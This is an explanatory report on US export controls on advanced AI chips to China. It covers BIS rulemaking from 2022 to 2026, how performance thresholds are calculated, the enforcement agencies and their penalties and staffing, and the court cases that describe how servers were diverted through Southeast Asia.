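# Enforcement of US export controls on AI chips, and whether the controls still fit the threats

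## What do US controls on AI chips cover, and what threat were they written for?

US export controls on AI chips require a government license to send the most powerful AI processors, or servers containing them, to China and certain other countries and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on license applications. It issued the first set in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since, most recently in November 2026. The rules are a small part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a much older rulebook that also governs machine tools, aircraft parts, encryption software and thousands of other items with both civilian and military uses.

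The controls are meant to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese developers and, through them, from the Chinese military. Without importing chips, a Chinese company can still rent them in a Malaysian data center, train its own model on the outputs of an American one, hire experienced engineers, or buy foreign chipmaking equipment and make chips in China. The 2022 rules mainly addressed physical shipments of chips, and much of the later rulemaking is an attempt to cover these other routes.

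### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Running the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results, billions of times for each word of an answer. Training, the process that sets the weights, repeats the same arithmetic over trillions of words of text. An AI chip is a processor that does many thousands of these calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built for video games.

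Nvidia lists its H200 chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes eight H200s just to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Training takes far more chips. Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations, a round figure for a very large model. One H200, at its theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, would need some 1,600 years. Ten thousand would need about two months, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at its peak. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into data centers and join them with very fast links. A university lab with a dozen chips can do useful research, but it cannot train a model of that size.

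### How a license requirement works

Under the EAR, whether a transaction needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and how they will use it.

Every item on BIS's control list has a classification number. AI chips for data centers fall under entry 3A090, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. Destinations are sorted into country groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules add Macau. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which nobody may send controlled items without a license. Since 2023 the chip rules have also applied to any Chinese-headquartered company, meaning one based in China or with its ultimate parent there, wherever it operates. An item that otherwise needs no license may still need one because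 of its intended use, for example if the exporter knows that it will end up in a missile program or a Chinese supercomputer.

BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of license application. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal. Under a "presumption of approval," the applicant can expect a license, but the government still sees the deal and can stop it. Case-by-case review falls between the two. License exceptions let some shipments go without an application, though the exporter must sometimes notify BIS first.

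The license requirement still applies after a chip leaves the United States. It covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between two parties within the same country. It can also cover chips that have never been in the United States. Manufacturers abroad make many of the best AI chips with American software, technology or tools, as BIS noted in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Under the EAR's foreign direct product rules, BIS claims jurisdiction over such chips when they are headed for particular places or buyers. Without these rules, the license requirement would not cover a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Shenzhen.

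A company that ships a covered chip to China without a license breaks the rules whatever it believed. If it sells to a trading firm in Singapore with a plausible website and the chips later turn up in China, much depends on whether it had "knowledge", which the EAR defines more broadly than everyday usage does. As Export Law Blog quotes the definition, knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of known facts, so a seller isn't safe if it deliberately avoids asking questions. Export Law Blog also notes that the definition leaves open whether one employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

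BIS has begun to apply this definition in full. In a July 2025 settlement, Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, accepted a $95 million BIS penalty and $45 million in Justice Department forfeitures over exports to Chinese supercomputer developers (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) treats the case as an escalation because BIS went beyond actual knowledge and relied on what the exporter had reason to know, including its awareness that a circumstance was highly probable. BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that should make a seller stop and ask questions. If a seller ignores one, BIS can more easily prove knowledge later.

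### Which chips count

BIS needs a way to tell a restricted chip from an ordinary one, and it uses a score called total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second, over all its processing units. The factor of 2 is included because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets already use that convention, so in practice the score is the advertised number of trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operand. Hardware can usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and multiplying by the bit length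 cancels that difference so that chips can be compared fairly.

For the H200 the sum needs a little care. Nvidia's specifications give 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but a footnote in the data sheet from Nvidia (2023) marks the figure "with sparsity". That is the speed when half of the weights are zeros in a regular pattern and the chip can skip them. BIS counts ordinary dense arithmetic, which runs at half the rate, 1,979 trillion. So:

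1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures are 1,979 with sparsity and 989.5 without, and 989.5 × 16 again gives 15,832. Anyone who missed the footnote would use the sparsity figure and get 31,664. That would wrongly put the H200 above the 21,000 limit in the case-by-case licensing policy for sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), which covers the chip. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 each, which is close to the calculated figure.

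A second measure, performance density, divides the TPP by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Entry 3A090 combines the two:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS set these thresholds in October 2023 and repeated them in February 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's account of the November 2026 rule, lists no change to them among the rule's significant changes. The H200 scores more than three times the top threshold. The density test exists because a buyer could otherwise wire together a larger number of small chips. A chip that scores only 1,600 is still in the top tier if its silicon measures less than about 270 square millimeters, roughly a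 third the size of the H200's.

The entry excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers and score below 4,800, which leaves out most gaming cards. It does cover the most powerful gaming cards, but a license exception allows their sale to China after the exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need beside the processor.

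### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on October 7. It created the chip entries 3A090 and 4A090, required a license to send those items to China, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. It also put a separate control on items for Chinese supercomputers, claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made chips, tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, and restricted the equipment used to make advanced chips. The rule was meant to stop China from both buying and producing the best chips. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect at once, and the chip entries followed on October 21. BIS later defended the haste by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools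 and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

In 2022 a chip needed a license only if it had both a high processing score and a very fast connection to other chips. Nvidia quickly responded by designing the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with the processing power of its top products but a slower connection, and sold them legally.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS wrote that it had learned some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", so it dropped the connection test and introduced TPP and performance density. It had also seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China, so it added the headquarters test and required licenses for a much longer list of countries from which chips might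 be re-exported. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan among them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total before November 2026 at about 40. BIS would presume approval for countries other than Macau and those in D:5, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country.

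In December 2024 BIS turned to China's own chip industry. It controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and extended its jurisdiction over equipment made abroad with American technology. It also added firms to the Entity List to impair their ability to make advanced chips or the tools for making them. BIS reasoned that a ban on buying chips serves little purpose once the buyer can make them, and it cited Beijing's stated ambition of an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry.

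In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security took its most ambitious step, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Instead of adding countries one by one, the rule required a license for the most advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Mondaq, 18 close allies could receive chips under a license exception, while China, Russia and the other embargoed countries remained barred. The remaining countries, well over 100, needed a license, an exception or a special authorization for trusted data centers, and most of their large purchases would have counted against national allocations. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

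The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the rule to stop chips from leaking to China through third countries, and officials quoted in its release spoke of "serious circumvention". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave a broader reason: the United States should not let the technology move offshore, and the world's AI should run on "American rails". A worldwide quota serves this second purpose much more obviously than the first. In the same week, BIS issued a companion rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries now had to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise, for example through an attestation from a BIS-approved designer. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese designers from getting restricted chips made under a misleading description.

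The AI Diffusion Rule never operated. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". Nvidia and its rival AMD had argued that the tiers would push second-tier countries toward Chinese suppliers, and the European Commission objected that the rule demoted dozens of countries. This account comes from ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, but the headline was premature. BIS had announced only a plan to rescind the rule and a decision not to enforce it, and the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

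The older controls remained in force during that time, but the half-removed rule left some doubt about which ones. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to issue guidance on May 31, 2026 to confirm that the 2023 headquarters test still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. By then, exporters had spent an uncomfortably long time unsure about one of the main provisions against diversion, the movement of a legal export to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid.

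BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, effective November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight, it replaced the worldwide license requirement with narrower ones and dropped the control on model weights. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil joined the list of destinations that require a license, with an exception for certain US-related parties. The United Arab Emirates, which BIS had upgraded to a favored country group in July, got its own license requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities. The new rule also covers chips bound for data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS meant this to stop those companies from renting computing power they could not lawfully buy. The agency's 2026 documents use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" when describing the same chips.

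### The threat BIS had in mind

The reasons BIS gave for the controls in 2022 were about the Chinese state's own use of advanced computing, and they were more military than the later debate about an AI race would suggest. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. Its weapons designers used supercomputers for calculations on nuclear warheads and hypersonic missiles, and the state used AI surveillance tools to track its citizens. Four of the 28 organizations that BIS singled out had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of supercomputers that the US government believed were used for nuclear explosive work.

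Large AI models were already part of BIS's argument, which mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and they became central a year later. In the 2023 rule, BIS described "large dual-use AI foundation models" as a danger in their own right, because they could help design weapons and improve battlefield decisions. By December 2024 it was also worried that such models could support offensive cyber operations and help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. The threat had changed, but the basic control was still a license requirement for chips above a certain score. Unlike a warhead simulation, which needs a supercomputer at a known institute, a general-purpose model can come from any company with enough chips, and anyone with a copy can use it.

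BIS said it restricted sales to China as a whole, and not just to its army, because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the defense sector. This policy makes it hard for an American seller to tell what a product is for, and the usual controls on military uses depend on the seller knowing. Restricting the item itself avoids that problem, but it also stops sales to Chinese hospitals and shopping sites.

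The most consequential assumption behind the controls designed for this threat was that only the holder of a chip gets its computing power, so keeping chips from Chinese companies would deny them that power. BIS's guidance on cloud services rested on it. In a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. As a result, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but "it appeared that they could rent time" on them elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

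It also put the check at the border. The license requirement formally covers later transfers too, but an application describes one shipment on a particular day, with a named buyer and a stated purpose. A chip works for years, and in that time it can change owners, buildings and users without going through customs again. Sellers are supposed to spot false buyers, but a distributor earns money from the sale and may be three intermediaries away from the machine's final location.

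Finally, the controls were based on the assumption that chips were the scarce ingredient. The government learns less from counting chips than it used to if a developer can get much of a model's ability by copying its outputs, if better methods let a developer use far fewer chips, or if China makes good chips of its own.

The 2022 rule also covered chipmaking equipment, technical knowledge and software, and it restricted American citizens who support advanced chip production in China, even if they export nothing. But the new license requirement for chips and their technology explicitly excluded deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. By October 2023, BIS was asking cloud companies to comment on know-your-customer requirements, which are checks on who their customers are and what they do. BIS therefore knew within about a year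 that people abroad could use a chip's computing power without the chip being exported, but it took three more years to write a specific rule about this.

### Three tests for each route

Smuggling, rental, copying, recruitment and domestic production strain these assumptions in different places, and the same three tests help to compare them.

More inspectors make no difference where the export rules don't apply. Shipping H200s into China without a license is plainly illegal, but until November 2026 it was legally unclear whether the EAR prohibited renting the same chips remotely from Beijing.

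A clear prohibition does little if violators run almost no risk of being caught, and some violations are easier to detect than others. A server has a serial number and has to be physically moved. A rental contract shows up in a data center's records if the operator keeps honest ones. Knowledge an engineer carries in memory leaves no trace.

A legal gap that lets through fifty chips is a minor problem, but one that lets through a hundred thousand can decide whether a Chinese company trains a leading model. Total processing performance (TPP), which the controls use to set legal limits, also gives a common unit for comparing the routes that supply chips. A thousand smuggled H200s and a thousand rented ones both come to about 15.8 million TPP, although the owner can keep using the smuggled chips after a rental contract would have ended. Copied models and departing engineers have no such unit,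 so estimates of the size of those routes are rougher.

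## Which agencies enforce the controls, and with what powers and staff?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the chip rules. Its licensing officers processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications and can object. A separate BIS branch, Export Enforcement, looks for violations. It has about 200 special agents in ten US field offices, who may carry firearms and make arrests, according to UA.News' *US Commerce Secretary accused of using BIS agents for security*. Its analysts search records for suspicious shipments, and its export control officers at US embassies visit foreign buyers.

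BIS can fine a company, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, through its National Security Division and local US attorneys. Customs and Border Protection can stop and open cargo at a port, and Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, investigates smuggling. Mondaq's *Tariffs, Export Controls, Sanctions, And All Of The Above* points out that their work overlaps with that of BIS because they all check who is involved, where the goods are going, and whether the payments match the paperwork. The FBI comes in when a foreign intelligence service may be involved. The intelligence agencies supply reports on foreign buyers, which BIS analysts use to choose whom to inspect.

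An interdepartmental committee chaired by Commerce votes on additions to the Entity List, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then publishes them. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for a delayed listing that Treasury and other departments had supported. "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). But Commerce doesn't always write the rules. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed that month's chip rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

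### From a shipping record to a case

If a US distributor ships fifty AI servers to a trading company in Malaysia, it files a record of the shipment, and a BIS analyst may notice that the buyer is new, has no data center and has never bought anything similar. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that a case can also start with a whistleblower or with cargo held at a port.

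The analyst can then propose an end-use check, a visit to see whether the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. BIS makes some of these visits before it grants a license and most after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers the Russia and Belarus controls, describes the procedure. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company, or both. An officer arranges the visit through the embassy, inspects the site, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings. A "favorable" rating closes the matter. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as missing servers, and the analyst must open a lead for investigators. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company had no office at its stated address or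 refused entry. BIS then puts the buyer on an internal watch list and may add it to the public Unverified List, which bars exporters from using license exceptions for that buyer.

If the lead looks serious, a special agent takes it over. Agents can subpoena the distributor's invoices and emails, interview its staff and, in some cases, copy its computers. They look for payments from a company that is not named in the shipping documents, or for a freight forwarder listed as the final user. ALX Solutions, a California exporter whose owners face smuggling charges, had failed an end-use check in Singapore.

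The case can then be pursued as a civil matter, a criminal one, or both at once. An honest mistake can bring a civil penalty, but in a criminal case prosecutors must prove to a jury that the defendant broke the law willfully. Most cases end without a conviction. In fiscal 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 civil actions, and its investigations led to 65 convictions. These figures cover everything BIS investigates, and the convictions include people who smuggled guns to Mexico and a defendant in a fentanyl case involving drones.

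The Malaysian buyer may be beyond the reach of an American court, but BIS can put it on the Entity List. BIS doesn't need a trial to do this, only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. A listing can stop sales that would otherwise be lawful while agents are still investigating an earlier one. It also alerts the suspects, so investigators sometimes have a reason to delay it.

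### Penalties and the Applied Materials case

An individual who willfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. BIS can also issue a denial order, which cuts a person or company off from US exports.

David Peters, the head of Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee that the civil maximum of $374,000 is too low, and compared it with about $1.2 million under the law on arms exports (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). But the fixed sum rarely matters for AI servers, because the maximum can instead be twice the value of the transaction. In one alleged scheme, a buyer ordered 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips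 and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. Twice the price of one server is more than $374,000, and an order for three would raise the maximum above $1.2 million.

A maximum fine of twice the value of a sale deters sellers only if they are likely enough to be caught. A company that earns 10 cents on each dollar of sales should expect to lose money on illegal ones if its chance of paying the maximum is above 5 percent. For a smuggler who earns 50 cents on the dollar, the chance would have to be above 25 percent. Individuals also have to consider the risk of prison, but a company can treat even a large fine as a business expense.

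In February 2026, BIS imposed the maximum civil penalty on Applied Materials, a California maker of chipmaking equipment. BIS had told the company by letter in September 2020 that it needed a license to sell certain items to SMIC, China's leading foundry, and added SMIC to the Entity List three months later. Applied Materials feared that waiting for a license could put $1 billion a year of business at risk, according to an account of the settlement by Kharon, a sanctions and export risk research firm. So it partly built its ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, in the United States and sent them to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them to China without a license.

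The company's compliance staff had reasoned that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and so made them Korean. Customs officials do use that test to decide where an import comes from, but it appears nowhere in the EAR. A product made abroad can escape the EAR if it contains only a small share of controlled American parts and no other rule covers it, and the staff applied this exemption to the implanters. BIS treated them as American products throughout, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains. The shipments were worth $126 million, so the maximum was:

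2 × $126 million = $252 million

The Applied Materials penalty was the second-largest in BIS's history, but it was only about a quarter of the annual business the company had feared losing, and it came more than five years after the BIS letter. It should make large manufacturers check their legal reasoning, though a front company that closes after three shipments has much less to lose. Companies that report their own violations are treated more leniently. Bosch, the German engineering group, disclosed that it had sold sensors and software to Huawei without the required licenses. In June 2026 it settled for about $36 million, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

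### Staff, money and inspections

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS's Export Enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and $122 million in fiscal 2026. The administration requested $301 million for 2027, which would raise enforcement posts from 299 to 669 and officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would slightly more than double its staff. The administration sought $450 million for BIS as a whole, and the Senate bill would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

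The overseas posts matter most for chips. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware reported that Senate investigators had counted 11 export control officers worldwide. Fortune (2024), covering the same investigation, reported a shortage of Chinese speakers and China experts. BIS has since begun hiring, and its new funding covers officers for Finland and for Taiwan, where many of the chips come from. Kessler's figure of 25 overseas officials is about twice the number of special agents The Atlantic found stationed abroad in November 2026, probably because Kessler's figure includes other staff or unfilled posts.

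BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 after shipment. Its export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks. If there were between 12 and 25 officers, each averaged roughly 65 to 135 checks that year, in addition to training local companies and dealing with host governments.

These checks cover every kind of product, so it is hard to tell how many involved AI servers. Prosecutors accuse three people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China. At $227,000 each, that would be about 11,000 servers, roughly six times the number of post-shipment visits BIS made worldwide, for all products, in fiscal 2025. One visit can cover a whole data center, so BIS doesn't need a visit for every server, but it does need to pick the right buildings.

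The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 shipments to China and Hong Kong for checks, out of about 1.79 million exports, or roughly one in 10,000. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect, so the ratio looks worse than it is. The poor follow-up is harder to excuse. Of 642 checks approved over five years, 99 were still open at the time of the audit, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned of this backlog from the auditors. In 13 other cases, analysts had failed to put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list.

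BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that it "has not taken adequate action" on China. It argued that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement and blamed weaknesses left by the previous administration. The audit covers fiscal 2020 to 2024, so it can't show how well BIS has done since.

### What slows a case

Cases generally take four to five years from opening to closure, according to the Office of Inspector General. A server may therefore do most of its useful work before a case over its export ends. The office's auditors found that BIS had opened 290 cases involving Russia or Belarus in the period they examined and closed seven, too few to judge how well BIS handles prosecutions.

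Some of the delay comes from old software. BIS analysts search millions of shipping records with manual queries and spreadsheets, and their case system can't combine data from different sources or flag risky shipments automatically. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". Analysts' methods also vary. One looked at shipments up to a year old, while another went back five years. The auditors had reported the same problem in 2020, and the guides BIS wrote in response mostly explained how to enter data.

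American officers have no police powers in Malaysia or China, so they need the buyer to let them in and usually need the host government's cooperation. Buyers therefore get advance notice, which gives dishonest ones time to move servers or borrow some for the inspection. An officer who finds the right number of servers still learns little about where they will be in six months. A lawyer told Kharon that Chinese distributors have become less willing to identify their customers since Beijing instructed businesses to ignore some US sanctions.

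US export filings cover goods leaving the United States, so a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Singapore may never appear in them. The chip designer, the server maker and the distributor hold the best records of such sales. BIS can demand these records, but it first has to suspect a violation. Commerce sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, at least four months after it began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, and before the Justice Department took the lead (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). Until agents obtain these records, they depend largely on sellers to question their own customers and report what they find.

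The incomplete removal of the AI Diffusion Rule left sellers in some doubt about which rules applied from May 2025 on. This is a problem for prosecutors in particular, because a defendant can more credibly deny acting willfully when the rules are confusing. Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS also shared less information with the public in the same period. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) similarly describes a department that emphasizes enforcement while engaging less with industry.

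### The suspended half-ownership rule

The Entity List has traditionally covered only the organizations named on it, so a listed company could set up a legally separate subsidiary and exporters could sell to it unless some other control applied. On September 30, 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule to end this. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by half or more, directly or through other companies. It adds their stakes together, so it covers a business if one listed company owns 30 percent and another owns 20 percent (The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*). The rule doesn't cover a business that a listed company controls without owning half, for example by appointing the whole board while holding 49 percent of the shares.

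The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year in November 2025. Shortly before the year ran out, it extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States had agreed to the suspension in a trade truce under which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports, and that the new date matches the end of the extended truce. If BIS doesn't act again, the rule will take effect again when the suspension ends.

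The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because the 2023 headquarters test already covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It matters more for chipmaking parts, weaker chips and other goods outside that test, and for subsidiaries of listed companies based outside China. Unless another control applies, an exporter can still lawfully sell those goods to a listed company's unlisted subsidiary, even if it couldn't sell them to the parent.

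### BIS's record and its critics

BIS argues that penalties were too small to change behavior before 2025 but are now large enough. Civil and criminal penalties from its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. By July 2026, according to Kessler, BIS had imposed twice as much in civil penalties as in all of 2025. It has also become much stricter about licenses for listed companies, granting 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 granted under the Biden administration.

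A few settlements account for much of the rise in civil penalties. The $95 million penalty on Cadence made up nearly nine-tenths of the 2025 total, and the Applied Materials settlement alone accounts for the doubling in 2026. Because cases take four or five years, these totals also reflect violations from around 2020 more than the number of chips getting through now. The increase in indictments is better evidence of a broader enforcement effort, though it also covers all exports, not just chips.

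Four former Commerce officials, speaking anonymously, gave a much harsher account in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. They said that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that the department's leaders did nothing. They also said that decisions were held up because Kessler had to approve even the smallest ones, and estimated that up to 50 skilled staff had left in 18 months. Commerce did not respond to CBS. Outsiders can't easily check most of this, but public records confirm one central complaint. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 9, 2025 and late November 2026, the first gap of a year or more since 2008.

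When House members asked in July about the lack of listings, Kessler presented enforcement as the measure that matters, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026). A fine can deter the next company, but it can't recover the chips and usually comes years late. A listing is quicker and needs less proof, so it works better against a foreign buyer that is still placing orders. BIS can use both, so an increase in settlements doesn't explain why it went a year without listings.

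RedState, citing The Atlantic, reported that Commerce also assigned BIS agents, three or four at a time, to Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail. The department called the assignments temporary and cited threats against Lutnick. That is about 2 percent of the agents, too few to explain the backlog, but it's an odd use of investigators the department describes as overburdened. On November 20, 2026, Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced computing chips.

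## How are restricted chips smuggled to China, and how many get through?

To get a covered chip into China without a license, a smuggler has to mislead someone about its destination. American court records describe in some detail how this works, but they are a poor guide to how many chips get through. Published ranges for the number that had reached China by the end of 2025 run from the equivalent of about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.6 million.

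### From Nvidia to a buyer in China

Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the finished servers to data centers and cloud providers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described this chain to senators in December 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Sales often go through distributors, and owners can resell their machines.

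In the main American cases, Nvidia's sale to the server maker looks genuine. A company in a country such as Malaysia or Thailand then orders servers from that maker and falsely certifies that it will use them itself. Until November 2026, most sales to those countries needed no license, so a believable false customer could order servers without review by BIS's licensing officers. Once the servers arrive, the buyer or a freight company sends them on to Hong Kong or mainland China by a route that doesn't pass through an American port.

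Other smugglers buy chips inside the United States, because a domestic sale needs no license. They buy through people who pose as ordinary American customers, then export the chips under a false description.

Once the chips reach China, dealers there can legally sell them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, collected press reports on this market for its smuggling study, *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, many with only dozens of chips to sell. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000 chips. Resale prices can be one and a half to two times what the server maker charged, so a smuggler may keep up to half of the resale price.

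### The main prosecutions

The Justice Department had brought roughly six AI chip smuggling cases by December 2026, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. The convictions so far come from guilty pleas. The sums in the table mix completed sales, attempts and allegations, so adding them up would be a mistake.

| Case | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
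| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million in chips exported or nearly exported | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion in servers bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted within weeks | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| 750 servers, Georgia | $170 million order, never completed | Three people charged in March 2026 |
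| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million in servers allegedly diverted | Owner charged in September 2026 |

The evidence is firmest for Operation Gatekeeper because Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on October 10, 2025. Prosecutors announced the pleas two months later. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in funding came by wire from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 18, 2026.

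The $160 million figure includes attempted exports, and Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of Hao Global's chips as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. Other cases in Epoch's database imply a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips, which would mean that fewer than a third got through. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash during the wider investigation.

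The remaining Gatekeeper charges are unproven. Prosecutors say that people working for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that shippers declared the chips as generic computer parts. Prosecutors also accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of helping to arrange inspections of the mislabeled chips and to make up a story to get a detained shipment released. Both men pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China.

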